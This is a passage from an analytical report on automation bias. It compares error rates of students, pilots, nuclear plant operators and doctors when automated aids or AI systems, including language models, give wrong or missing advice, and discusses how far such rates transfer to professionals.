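Applying the students' 65% to the pilots would have underestimated how many would shut down the engine. This does not mean that pilots are more prone to automation bias than students, because the pilots' figure comes from one dramatic event that called for a quick decision, and a different false warning might have fooled far fewer of them. The choice of cases mattered a good deal even with 64 used cars, and a rate based on a single event depends entirely on which event was chosen. The students' rate comes from six events, but they were all routine and very similar.

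The students also encountered failures far more often than pilots do. They had 12 in about 67 minutes, while a pilot may fly for months without seeing a false fire warning.

The student experiment also included a group that did the same task without the aid. Students missed 41% of events with the aid and 3% without it, which shows that the aid caused most of the omissions and that boredom or overload alone does not explain them. The pilot experiment had no unaided group because it varied accountability instead, so it can show that pilots miss events when automation fails but not how many they would have missed without automation.

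Aviation Today mentions a comparison of this kind among pilots, by other researchers. Of the crews with equipment that automatically sensed the state of the aircraft, 75% shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those using traditional paper checklists. The article doesn't give the number of crews, so the threefold difference is a rough guide at best. Still, it suggests that the type of aid can change what professionals do, as the presence of an aid did for students.

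### Does a second person help?

An airliner has two pilots, and analysts often lower their error estimates because a colleague may catch a mistake. Skitka (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested that assumption using the same kind of flight task. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped to watch the instruments and solved multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

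On average, individuals and pairs missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not flag (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six false instructions (54%). Working in pairs did not detectably change either rate.

A simple calculation shows how far this is from two independent checks. Suppose a student working alone follows a false instruction with probability s, and a pair follows it only if both members would have done so independently. The pair's rate is then s². Since there were as many pairs as individuals, the overall average of 54% would require

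(s + s²) / 2 = 0.54, and so s = 0.65 and s² = 0.43

Individuals would have followed about 65% of the false instructions and pairs about 43%. The spread of the scores implies a standard error of roughly 6 percentage points for the difference between the groups, so the experiment would almost certainly have detected a gap of 22 points but could easily have missed one of 10. A second person may therefore help a little, but an analyst who multiplied the two error probabilities would be far too optimistic.

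The students in each pair had no training in working as a crew, though, and airline pilots practise challenging each other's decisions. The researchers ran a parallel simulator study at NASA with two-person professional crews, and Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem among them. The study had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it shows that having a trained colleague doesn't eliminate the errors, but it can't show how many errors the colleague prevents.

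The student crew experiment also compared three kinds of instruction.

| What the researchers told the students | False instructions followed |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the instruments | 64% |
| They must check it | 55% |
| They must check it, and people tend to make these two errors | 43% |

Only the last version made a statistically detectable difference, cutting commission errors by about a third compared with the first. It had no effect on omissions. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages did not reduce either error. The training may have worked only for commission errors because a false instruction gives people something to check, whereas nothing on the screen prompts a check when the aid is silent.

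The 64% in the first row is almost the same as the 65% in the earlier experiment, which used similar instructions but different students. Rates from one task can evidently be quite stable within one population. The researchers did not test the training on pilots in this experiment, and pilots might gain less from it if they have already learned about automation errors on the job.

### Experience and practice

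*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey's review of this field, concluded that complacency (monitoring an automated system too little) and automation bias both occur in naive and expert users, and that simple practice does not remove them. This is a much weaker claim than that expertise makes no difference, though analysts could easily confuse the two.

The experiments with pilots are good evidence that experts are not immune to errors with automated aids, since virtually all of the pilots acted on the false fire warning. The experiments do not show whether experts and novices make these errors equally often, because the students and pilots did not face the same events. The same research group also ran both sets of experiments, so any quirk in how it designed the aids' failures could have affected both sets of results.

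The part about practice also needs care, because neither group had long practice at catching failures. The students practised for ten minutes before the first experiment. The pilots had far more experience, but mostly of automation that worked, which may teach people to trust it. The training results are compatible with the review, since a third fewer commission errors is still far from none, but they are a reason not to assume that instruction cannot change automation bias.

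Later work has not settled how experience affects automation bias. In an Airbus A320 simulator, 35 licensed pilots dealt with a malfunction of the auto-throttle, which controls engine power. The less experienced pilots were on average less sensitive to automation bias than the more experienced ones, but their performance varied more. The experiment measured how long the bias lasted, not how often it led to an error, so an analyst can't derive an HEP multiplier from the result. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article on patient safety, describes the evidence on experience as conflicting.

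*Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) offers a reason why experience might not help. Early pilots judged heights, distances and weather by eye, and with practice they learned to recognise a good approach at a glance. Modern cockpits provide precise information, but pilots must check that the displays, settings and flight modes are consistent with one another. That takes deliberate reasoning, and a quick impression that everything looks right can be wrong.

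Mosier illustrates this with the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft was in a mode in which the setting "−33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft hit a mountain several miles short of the airport. Experience of judging approaches by eye would not have helped the pilots interpret the number in that mode.

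Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012), in *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*, go further and warn that experts' shortcuts may even be counterproductive with electronic displays. This is an argument about how pilots think, and neither work tests it by comparing experts with novices. If correct, it would help explain why radiologists rejected wrong advice more often than less specialised doctors did, while the pilots' expertise did so little to protect them from the false fire warning. Reading an X-ray depends heavily on recognising patterns, which the radiologists had trained to do, whereas checking a fire warning means deciding to consult five other indicators before acting.

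If that explanation is right, an analyst needs to know what kind of experience an operator has. Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu quote a 2010 US aviation safety review in which participants stressed that the quality of a pilot's training and experience matters far more than total flight time. A performance shaping factor based on years in the job would be the same for a pilot who has often practised catching automation failures and for one with equal years who has never seen any.

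## Students and licensed operators in nuclear simulators

The students and pilots in the aviation experiments faced different failures, which makes their error rates hard to compare. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory for nuclear energy, and at Chosun University in South Korea avoided that problem by giving students and professional operators the same simulated reactors, procedures and emergencies. Their Simplified Human Error Experimental Program (SHEEP) tests whether data on student errors can supplement the scarce data on operators. *An Empirical Study on the Use of the Rancor Microworld Simulator* (2020), the plan for the first experiment, describes an ambitious final goal the researchers want to reach, which is to use students' performance on a simple simulator to infer how operators perform in a full-scope simulator, a replica of a plant's control room.

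SHEEP did not study AI advice. Participants followed written procedures and used conventional automation, such as a controller that moves the control rods to reach a chosen setting. The students were also much closer to professionals than online volunteers are, since all were final-year or graduate students of nuclear engineering who had taken courses such as reactor theory, reactor control and simulator operation. If their error rates don't transfer to operators, there is even less reason to expect rates from lay participants to transfer. But close agreement between the students and operators would be weak evidence that lay participants' rates transfer too.

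### Two simple simulators and a full-scope database

The first experiment used the Rancor Microworld, a one-person reactor simulator that runs on a laptop. Its screen shows alarms, main readings, a diagram of the pumps and pipes, and the controls. Park and colleagues recruited 20 students and 20 operators from Korean nuclear plants. Nineteen of the operators held a licence, and the other was an acting turbine operator with 14 years' experience. Students had about three hours of training on Rancor and operators about two. Each person then completed six of ten scenarios, including three routine operations, such as starting up the reactor, and three failures, such as a burst steam generator tube.

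The researchers later added the Compact Nuclear Simulator (CNS), which the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute modelled on a 900-megawatt Westinghouse reactor. CNS is also simplified, but its systems and screens are more complicated than Rancor's. Thirty-six students and 36 operators took part across the two simulators.

The Korean institute also runs the Human Reliability Data Extraction project (HuREX), which records errors by professional crews during regular training in full-scope simulators. Its data on digital control rooms come from 165 training records from 2017 to 2019. The SHEEP participants used paper procedures, so for procedure-related tasks the researchers compared them with HuREX crews in analogue control rooms.

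All three datasets use the same classification of tasks and errors, which counts any departure from the procedure as an error, even if it was corrected. The setting and stakes were the same for students and operators, since both groups used the same simulators and neither could damage a real plant. But the groups differed in age as well as expertise, with 18 of the 20 operators on Rancor over 40. *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*, a workload comparison from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's research, has the same problem. Its 71 student novices averaged 20 years old, while its two groups of expert operators averaged 46 and 56.

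### How much more often students made errors

Park, Boring and Ulrich (2024) give the fullest counts in *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*, a report for the Commission. An opportunity is a point in the scenario that calls for a particular task, such as checking an alarm or closing a valve.

| Simulator | Students | Operators | Ratio of error rates |
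|---|---|---|---|
| Rancor | 78 errors in 8,307 opportunities (0.94%) | 54 in 8,368 (0.65%) | 1.5 |
| CNS | 86 in 9,048 (0.95%) | 28 in 9,360 (0.30%) | 3.2 |

Rough 95% intervals for the ratios, calculated as if each error were independent, are 1.0 to 2.1 on Rancor and 2.1 to 4.9 on CNS. The true uncertainty is larger because errors tended to come from the same people. In the CNS start-up scenario, three students made 19 of the 28 student errors. Eight of the 28 came from two students who each misread the same two indicators twice.

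A second analysis of the two simulators finds similar ratios between student and operator error rates but explains them differently. In *Comparison of Error Rate Depending on Operator Expertise and Simulator Complexity*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2023) report average error rates of 0.95% for students and 0.59% for operators on Rancor, and 1.68% and 0.51% on CNS. They conclude that the more complex simulator, CNS, raised the students' error rate and left the operators' unchanged, and they report a statistically significant interaction between expertise and simulator (p = 0.021). In the counts above, however, the students' rate is nearly the same on both simulators, and the operators' rate on CNS is less than half their rate on Rancor.

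The most likely reason is that Yang and colleagues calculated an error rate for each run and then averaged the rates. Suppose someone makes five errors in a run of 50 tasks and five in a run of 200. The two rates average 6.25%, but the pooled rate is ten errors in 250 tasks, or 4%. Averaging gives a short run with many errors as much weight as a long one. To estimate an HEP, an analyst would normally pool the counts.

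By either method, the gap between students and operators is about twice as wide on CNS as on Rancor. Twenty of the 36 people in each group used Rancor and presumably the other 16 used CNS, so part of the difference may be due to one set of students being better than the other. Even so, an analyst has no single student-to-operator ratio to apply to a third simulator, let alone to a real control room.

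### The gap depends on the task

The overall rates combine very different tasks. On Rancor, neither group made any errors in checking alarms, reading values, comparing values or judging trends, and these tasks made up 27% of the opportunities for error. Adding more alarm checks to the scenarios would lower both overall rates without anyone performing better, so the overall rates can't be used as the HEP for any particular task.

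| Task | Students, Rancor | Operators, Rancor | Students, CNS | Operators, CNS | Operators, full-scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking an indicator | 0.4% (6 of 1,370) | 0% (0 of 1,417) | 1.3% (22 of 1,754) | 0.6% (10 of 1,786) | 0.2% (19 of 9,572) |
| Moving between procedure steps | 0.9% (9 of 993) | 1.5% (15 of 982) | 0.9% (28 of 2,958) | 0.2% (6 of 3,038) | 5.6% (4 of 71) |
| Simple controls, such as opening a valve | 0.15% (2 of 1,342) | 0.15% (2 of 1,323) | 0.9% (9 of 963) | 0.8% (8 of 1,041) | 1.3% (37 of 2,762) |
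| Dynamic control | 50% (22 of 44) | 35% (15 of 43) | 4.2% (5 of 118) | 0.8% (1 of 128) | 5.2% (29 of 556) |
| Interpreting the situation | No data | No data | 20% (10 of 50) | 0% (0 of 47) | 0.5% (1 of 213) |

Students and operators differed most clearly in interpreting the situation, which includes diagnosing a fault and judging the overall state of the plant. On CNS, students made ten errors in 50 opportunities and operators made none in 47. With so few opportunities, the operators' true HEP could still be as high as about 6%, but the full-scope data, with one error in 213, suggest that it is well below that. Of the tasks in the table, interpreting the situation is the most similar to judging whether an AI's diagnosis is right. An analyst who used the students' 20% rate for operators would probably overestimate the operators' HEP many times over.

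With simple controls, students and operators had practically the same error rate on each simulator. Knowing reactor theory doesn't help much in clicking the right button. On Rancor, operators made more errors than students in moving through the procedures, because they left out nine steps and the students only two. The operators may have been working partly from habits formed at their own plants, but with counts this small, the difference could also be due to chance. On CNS, the students' error rate for the same task was almost five times the operators'.

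### Separating the person from the simulator

Comparing students on Rancor with operators in a full-scope simulator changes both the person and the simulator. The two effects can be separated for dynamic control, in which someone keeps adjusting a control while the plant responds, for example to cool the reactor. The students' error rate on Rancor was about 9.6 times the operators' rate in full-scope simulators, and this ratio is the product of two others:

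50% / 5.2% = (50% / 34.9%) × (34.9% / 5.2%), or about 9.6 = 1.4 × 6.7

The error rate falls by a factor of 1.4 when operators replace students on Rancor, and by another factor of 6.7 when the operators move from Rancor to a full-scope simulator. The second factor includes the effects of everything that changed with the simulator, such as the scenarios and the colleagues who share the work in a real control room. Speed may also matter, because a person on Rancor has less time to correct a rising temperature. *Rancor-HUNTER* (Ulrich, Boring and colleagues, 2025) reports that Rancor runs faster than a real plant so that a scenario takes only five to ten minutes.

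A correction for the simulator has to vary by task. For dynamic control, operators' error rate on Rancor was 6.7 times their full-scope rate, but on CNS it was about a seventh of the full-scope rate. For simple controls, the rate on Rancor was about a ninth of the full-scope rate. Thomas Ulrich, who developed Rancor, wrote that it appeared to overestimate human error probabilities compared with a full-scope simulator (Ulrich, 2022, in *Studying Control Room Operations on a Shoestring Budget*). The totals support this. On the task types that both simulators cover, full-scope operators made 102 errors in 24,697 opportunities, or 0.41%, compared with 0.65% for operators on Rancor. But dividing every Rancor rate by the ratio of those totals would worsen the estimate for simple controls, which is already too low.

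Park and colleagues reported that HEPs from SHEEP and HuREX differed by up to about sixty times. That figure matches errors of commission in dynamic control, for which their paper gives an HEP of 0.5 for students on Rancor and 0.00854 for full-scope operators. However, the same paper lists nine operator errors in 556 opportunities, which gives an HEP of 0.016, as in the 2024 report, and a difference of about 31 times. Including omissions lowers the ratio to 9.6, because full-scope operators made 20 omissions in dynamic control and the students on Rancor made none. Park, Boring and Kim (2021), in *A Comparison of Human Error Probabilities Collected from HuREX and SHEEP Frameworks*, had found a difference of about 75 times using an older HuREX dataset.

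The kinds of error also differed between the simulators. On Rancor, students made 74 errors of commission and four of omission, while operators made 38 of commission and 16 of omission. The full-scope data had more errors of omission (131) than of commission (58). Park and colleagues suggest that a simple simulator gives people fewer tasks to forget. Most of the errors of commission on Rancor were rule violations, such as moving to the next step before the reactor had reached the required level. An analyst who ignored the rates and used Rancor only to identify which errors to look for could still concentrate on the wrong kind.

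Operators also corrected a larger share of their errors. On Rancor, operators corrected 12 of 52 and students corrected 6 of 68. On CNS, operators corrected 3 of 27 and students corrected none of 82. These figures exclude actions that no procedure called for. Counting only uncorrected errors raises the student-to-operator error ratio for these tasks from 1.3 to 1.6 on Rancor and from 3.1 to 3.5 on CNS. Experiments on AI advice measure something closer to uncorrected errors.

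### What practice changed

Some of the gap between students and operators may be due to students' unfamiliarity with the task, which practice can reduce. In *An Experimental Investigation of Students' Learning Effects*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2023) had 16 nuclear engineering students use Rancor in four sessions about two weeks apart, with four scenarios in each.

| Group | Error rate | Compared with operators |
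|---|---|---|
| Students, session 1 | 0.0236 | 4.0 times |
| Students, session 2 | 0.0125 | 2.1 times |
| Students, session 3 | 0.0075 | 1.3 times |
| Students, session 4 | 0.0067 | 1.1 times |
| Operators in the earlier experiment | 0.0059 | |

From the second session onwards, the students' error rate did not differ significantly from the operators'. But in the second session it was still twice as high, so the lack of a significant difference there reflects the small sample more than the students' skill. By the fourth session the two rates were close. The students remained slower, taking 6.5 seconds per task compared with the operators' 4.8.

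The operators had no such practice. Their error rate comes from the earlier experiment, in which they had two hours of training and ran six scenarios, whereas the students had already run 12 by the start of their fourth session. With the same amount of practice, the operators might also have improved and kept their lead. The study shows that well-trained students can match the error rate of operators who are new to Rancor, but it doesn't show that they can match operators who know it well.

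Students' error rates also differed considerably between experiments. In their first session, these 16 students made errors at about two and a half times the rate of the 20 students in the earlier Rancor experiment (0.0236 against 0.0095), although both groups came from the same university department. This gap was larger than the one between students and operators in the earlier experiment. Differences in preparation, scenarios or ability could explain it. An analyst who had only one of these student groups would get a very different ratio depending on which group it was.

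Most online experiments on AI advice resemble the first session, since participants have had only minutes with the task. An operator's error rate after months of use may be closer to that of practised students. But students practising on Rancor mainly learn a simple set of screens and procedures. The experiment did not measure whether practice would also close the gap in diagnosing faults, where the CNS students did worst.

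The students' ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to their performance. On a questionnaire about situation awareness (how well a person understands what is happening in the plant), the students averaged 28.9 in the first session and 33.6 in the last, while the operators averaged 20.2. Yet in the first session, the students made four times as many errors as the operators. Yang and colleagues suspect that the students were overconfident.

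### Workload and errors

Even if absolute error rates don't transfer from students to operators, the effects of performance shaping factors might. Heavy workload, for example, might raise the error rate by the same proportion in both groups. Park, Boring and colleagues (2022), in *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration*, tested how workload was related to errors in the first Rancor experiment. After each scenario, participants rated their workload on a scale from aviation, with higher scores meaning more mental effort. Students averaged 4.15 and operators 3.12.

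Students made more errors in scenarios they rated as more demanding, with a correlation of 0.485. Among operators, the correlation was 0.168 and not statistically significant. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in error rates that is associated with workload, about 24% for students and 3% for operators. The correlation for both groups combined was 0.435, and an analyst who saw only that figure might wrongly assume it applied to operators.

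The operators' result doesn't rule out an effect of workload. With 120 runs in each group, a rough 95% interval for their correlation is about 0 to 0.34, and it should be wider because each person contributed six runs. The operators also found the scenarios easier and made fewer errors, so there was less variation to detect. Park and colleagues infer that the students were under enough pressure to hurt their performance, while the operators worked at a comfortable level. If so, operators in a harder emergency might show the same pattern as the students.

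Workload may not explain all of the students' correlation either. The students rated their workload after finishing the scenario, and someone who has just shut down the reactor by mistake may remember the work as harder than it was. For both reasons, a workload multiplier from the student data could be too large for operators in routine work, and SHEEP can't show whether it would be right for them in an emergency.

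### Students, operators and automation

SHEEP's analysis of automation is the part closest to AI advice. Participants started up the Rancor reactor in three ways: fully automatically, with manual control of the rods, and with manual control of the water supply to the steam generators. Automatic rod control required them to choose a target and press a button, while manual control required them to move the rods themselves and watch the result. Park and colleagues labelled each task as automated or manual, recorded whether the participant made an error, and related the two with a logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes.

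They report a coefficient of 4.119 for students, significant only at the 90% level, and 1.683 for operators, which was not significant. They read these coefficients as multiples of the HEP, so that students would be 4.119 times as likely to make an error on an automated task as on a manual one. But a logistic regression coefficient is ordinarily the logarithm of an odds ratio, so 4.119 would mean that automation multiplied the odds of an error by about 61. The correlation between automation and errors among students was only 0.094, which makes such a large effect hard to believe, so the published figures are probably odds ratios already.

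An odds ratio is close to a ratio of error rates only when errors are rare. If students made errors on 1% of manual tasks, an odds ratio of 4.119 would imply errors on 4.0% of automated ones, or four times as many. If they made errors on 20% of manual tasks, the same odds ratio would imply 51%, or about two and a half times as many. An analyst therefore needs the error rate on manual tasks to convert the odds ratio into a ratio of error rates.

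Park and colleagues suggest that expertise may protect operators from the problem, but the operators' non-significant result is not evidence that automation has no effect on them. Their estimated odds ratio was also above 1, and the analysis didn't test whether it differed from the students'. If the students' p-value was between 0.05 and 0.1, as the use of a 90% level suggests, the 95% interval for their odds ratio runs from slightly below 1 to about 20. If the operators' estimate was similarly imprecise, the data can't show whether the two groups differ.

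The report's explanation is that many students stopped watching the reactor core's temperature while the automatic control raised the power. If the temperature rises too far, the reactor trips, or shuts itself down. But the report's list of errors shows operators making the same mistake. In the fully automatic start-up, 15 students made 12 errors and 15 operators made 11. Three operators noticed the rising temperature too late, and their reactors tripped. In all, the list describes six trips by operators and three by students.

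These numbers are too small to show that operators did worse. They also don't contradict the regression, which compares automated tasks with manual ones. If operators made about as many errors on manual start-ups, the regression would show little effect of automation even though they often failed on the automatic start-up. An analyst estimating the probability of a trip needs the error rate itself, and in this scenario the operators had no visible advantage.

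None of these figures is an overreliance rate, because the automatic control gave no wrong advice. It moved the rods as instructed, and the errors came from what people did or failed to do while using it. The students with the aviation aid failed to check information that was wrong or missing, whereas people here failed to watch something the automation was not designed to monitor. An AI adviser could cause both problems, and an analyst would need a separate HEP for each.

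### What the researchers want to do with the student data

The SHEEP researchers don't propose using student error rates in place of operators'. Park and colleagues describe student data as "complementing—but not replacing" data from experts in full-scope simulators, which Ulrich calls the gold standard. The reasons for using students are mainly practical. Full-scope simulators are expensive, operators have little time to spare, and screens in a replica control room are hard to redesign.

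Students have been most useful for finding faults in a design. Ulrich describes the development of a display for a system that diverts steam from a nuclear plant to a nearby factory. Operators first tried the prototype, and students then ran the same scenarios on a version in Rancor. Both groups reported similar usability problems, because they needed the same perceptual abilities to read the display. The designers revised it and then tested it with operators in a full-scope simulator. The team didn't ask students to judge how the new system would affect the running of a plant, which they couldn't have done. Students can help find design faults as long as they have trouble with the same parts of a screen as operators do, even if the two groups make errors at different rates.

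Inferring operators' HEPs from student data is more difficult, and the researchers hope to do it using the complexity of each task. In *A Framework to Integrate Human Reliability Data Obtained from Different Sources*, Park, Jang and colleagues (2022) score tasks on the number of actions, the amount of information, the logic of the steps, the knowledge required, and how hard it is to decide what to do. In full-scope simulators, tasks with higher scores tend to produce more errors. The researchers prepared 187 data points from Rancor for comparison on the same scale. If errors rose with complexity in a similar way on both simulators, the score could help link the two. The score alone would not account for differences between students and operators, because a procedure gets the same score whoever carries it out.

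In 2025, Ulrich and colleagues made the data much easier to collect by combining Rancor with HUNTER, software that simulates a virtual operator working through a procedure. Rancor now displays its procedures on screen and automatically records how long each step takes and whether the user makes an error. New users can produce useful data after 30 minutes of training. Analysts can also use the recordings to update the virtual operator's error rates and times. If the recordings come mostly from students, the virtual operator will make errors like a student, no matter how many simulations an analyst runs.

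Digital procedures of this kind can also check live readings and show the user whether the plant meets the condition for the next step. This is a simple form of advice, although it follows fixed rules and involves no AI. Researchers could make the check give wrong results on a few steps and count how often students and operators accept them. This would give an overreliance rate for each group on the same task, with the same wrong advice and the same consequences.

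## Experiments on AI advice with professionals only

Medical researchers have given wrong AI advice to hundreds of professionals. Their experiments can show whether patterns found in online volunteers reappear among professionals, and how much professionals differ from one another. Because the experiments include no lay participants, they can't show how much expertise lowers an error rate.

### Radiologists with more and less experience

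Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to place each mammogram (breast X-ray) in a category of BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the system some credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

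| Radiologists | Wrong after a right suggestion | Wrong after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20.3% | 80.2% |
| Moderately experienced | 18.7% | 75.2% |
| Very experienced | 17.7% | 54.5% |

Experience made hardly any difference to accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists made about a third fewer errors than the inexperienced ones, but still misread more than half of those mammograms.

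Because BI-RADS has more than two categories, the right-hand column gives only upper limits on overreliance. The experiment also compared correct suggestions with incorrect ones and had no condition without suggestions, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misread unaided.

Radiologists with the same level of experience may have been about equally susceptible to wrong AI suggestions. Each saw only 12 of them, so chance alone would spread the scores of identical radiologists by a standard deviation of roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The actual standard deviations were between 9 and 14 points.

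*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) describes a smaller experiment that included readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in an artery wall, on 20 brain scans. On scans where the AI flagged an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group's 30 readings presumably came from just three people, so this isn't good evidence that very experienced readers are immune to the AI's false alarms. Together with the mammography results, though, it suggests that experience protects against them.

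Professionals also make errors of omission when an AI fails to flag a problem. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. Eye tracking showed that they looked less at the cancers in those cases. The students with the aviation aid similarly missed events that the aid did not announce.

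*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the finding that experience helps. It analyses data from 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimates. The radiologists' error was the distance between their estimate and a reference value, on a scale from 0 to 100. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and having used AI tools did not predict who benefited from the AI. Radiologists who were predicted to benefit more improved by 0.07 points, while those predicted to benefit less improved by 0.09.

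However, Yu and colleagues averaged over all of the AI's advice, most of which was accurate. The AI was within 20 points of the reference value in 176,130 judgements and more than 80 points off in only 371. In those 371, seeing the AI's estimate increased the radiologists' error by an average of 16.8 points. If experience had halved that harm, the overall average would have changed by less than 0.02 points, far too little for the study to detect. So although their result can help a hospital decide who should get the AI, it doesn't show whether experienced radiologists are less likely to follow a serious error.

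The radiologists differed in how much they gained. After a correction for measurement noise, the half who gained more improved by 0.47 points on average, while the other half got worse by 0.36. Skill didn't predict who gained more either, although radiologists who were more accurate alone usually remained more accurate with the AI. Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on separate X-rays so that bad luck on a few of them wouldn't look like a lack of skill. When they used the same X-rays for both, the weaker radiologists falsely seemed to benefit more. An analyst should check for this mistake in any study claiming that AI helps the weakest professionals most.

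### Wrong advice from language models

Language models give their advice in fluent text, and doctors can often choose whether to consult them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

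The doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with some flawed ones scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the second group were sound. If both groups did equally well on the sound ones, and x is the accuracy after a flawed one, then

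(90.5% + x) / 2 = 76.1%, and so x = 61.7%

The doctors' first choice was therefore wrong in about 38% of cases with a flawed recommendation, compared with 9.5% in the group given sound recommendations. Using the trial's adjusted difference between the groups, 18.3 percentage points, would raise the 38% estimate to about 46%.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the flawed recommendations had no effect on the rest, they lowered accuracy among those who did consult it by 28.8/0.7, or 41 points, which implies an error rate of about 51%. An analyst has to decide whether to count all cases where wrong advice was available, which gives the 38% rate, or only those where the doctor had read it, which gives the 51% rate.

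The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may come from doctors lacking a correct recommendation rather than being misled by a wrong one. It also had no untrained doctors, so we can't tell whether the training reduced overreliance, though it clearly didn't eliminate it.

Doctors can also underuse good AI advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed similar vignettes. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. This suggests that the doctors with access relied on the model too little, although they may also have asked it less useful questions than the researchers did.

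The most detailed figures come from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a language-model system that searches medical documents and cites its sources. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then again after seeing CORA's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts make it possible to divide all 736 decisions by who was right at first:

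| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 61 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 44 |

When the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor switched to a wrong answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%). When both were wrong, the doctors corrected none of their 44 initial answers. Their error rate after wrong advice was therefore 61 of 92 (66%), compared with 48% on the same questions before they saw CORA's answer. As with the endoscopists and the veterinary radiologists, the doctors had already made most of these errors before seeing the advice.

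Some studies do not separate the errors that AI advice causes from those that professionals would have made without it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with radiology residents, counts a resident's answer as automation bias whenever it matches the AI's wrong suggestion.

The dermatologists underrelied on CORA at least as often as they overrelied on it. When they were initially wrong and CORA was right, they failed to reach the right answer in 61 of 171 cases (36%). CORA was right on 87.5% of the questions, so a doctor who always copied it would have beaten the group's 82.6%.

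Across the mammography experiment and these two trials, professionals' error rates after wrong advice ranged from about 38% to 80%. The lay overreliance rates of 56% for used cars and about 74% for hotel reviews fall within that range, although the doctors faced much harder tasks. An analyst can't expect a low rate just because the participants were professionals.

### Whether explanations help professionals

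In the lay experiments, explanations often made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect advice, except in tasks such as the mazes, where the explanations exposed errors in the advice. If professionals know enough to find the flaws in an explanation, explanations should reduce their overreliance.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested AI advice with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations based on the patient's chest X-ray. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1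 with explanations.

Explanations recovered about 2.3 of the lost points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. That interval is too wide to confirm Jabbour and colleagues' conclusion that explanations did not mitigate the harm, since a gain of 7.2 points would have removed almost two-thirds of it.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description, and asked for a diagnosis in their own words. Some radiologists worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step account of the reasoning. The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2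 points more accurate than the group shown the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that explaining the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

The acceptance rates don't support that explanation:

| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's accuracy | Wrong diagnoses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30.4% |
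| Ranked list (first diagnosis only) | 65% | 63.3% to 80.0% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists accepted GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a plain diagnosis. Some of their higher accuracy with step-by-step reasoning probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 made fewer errors when it wrote out its reasoning. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from the step-by-step explanations.

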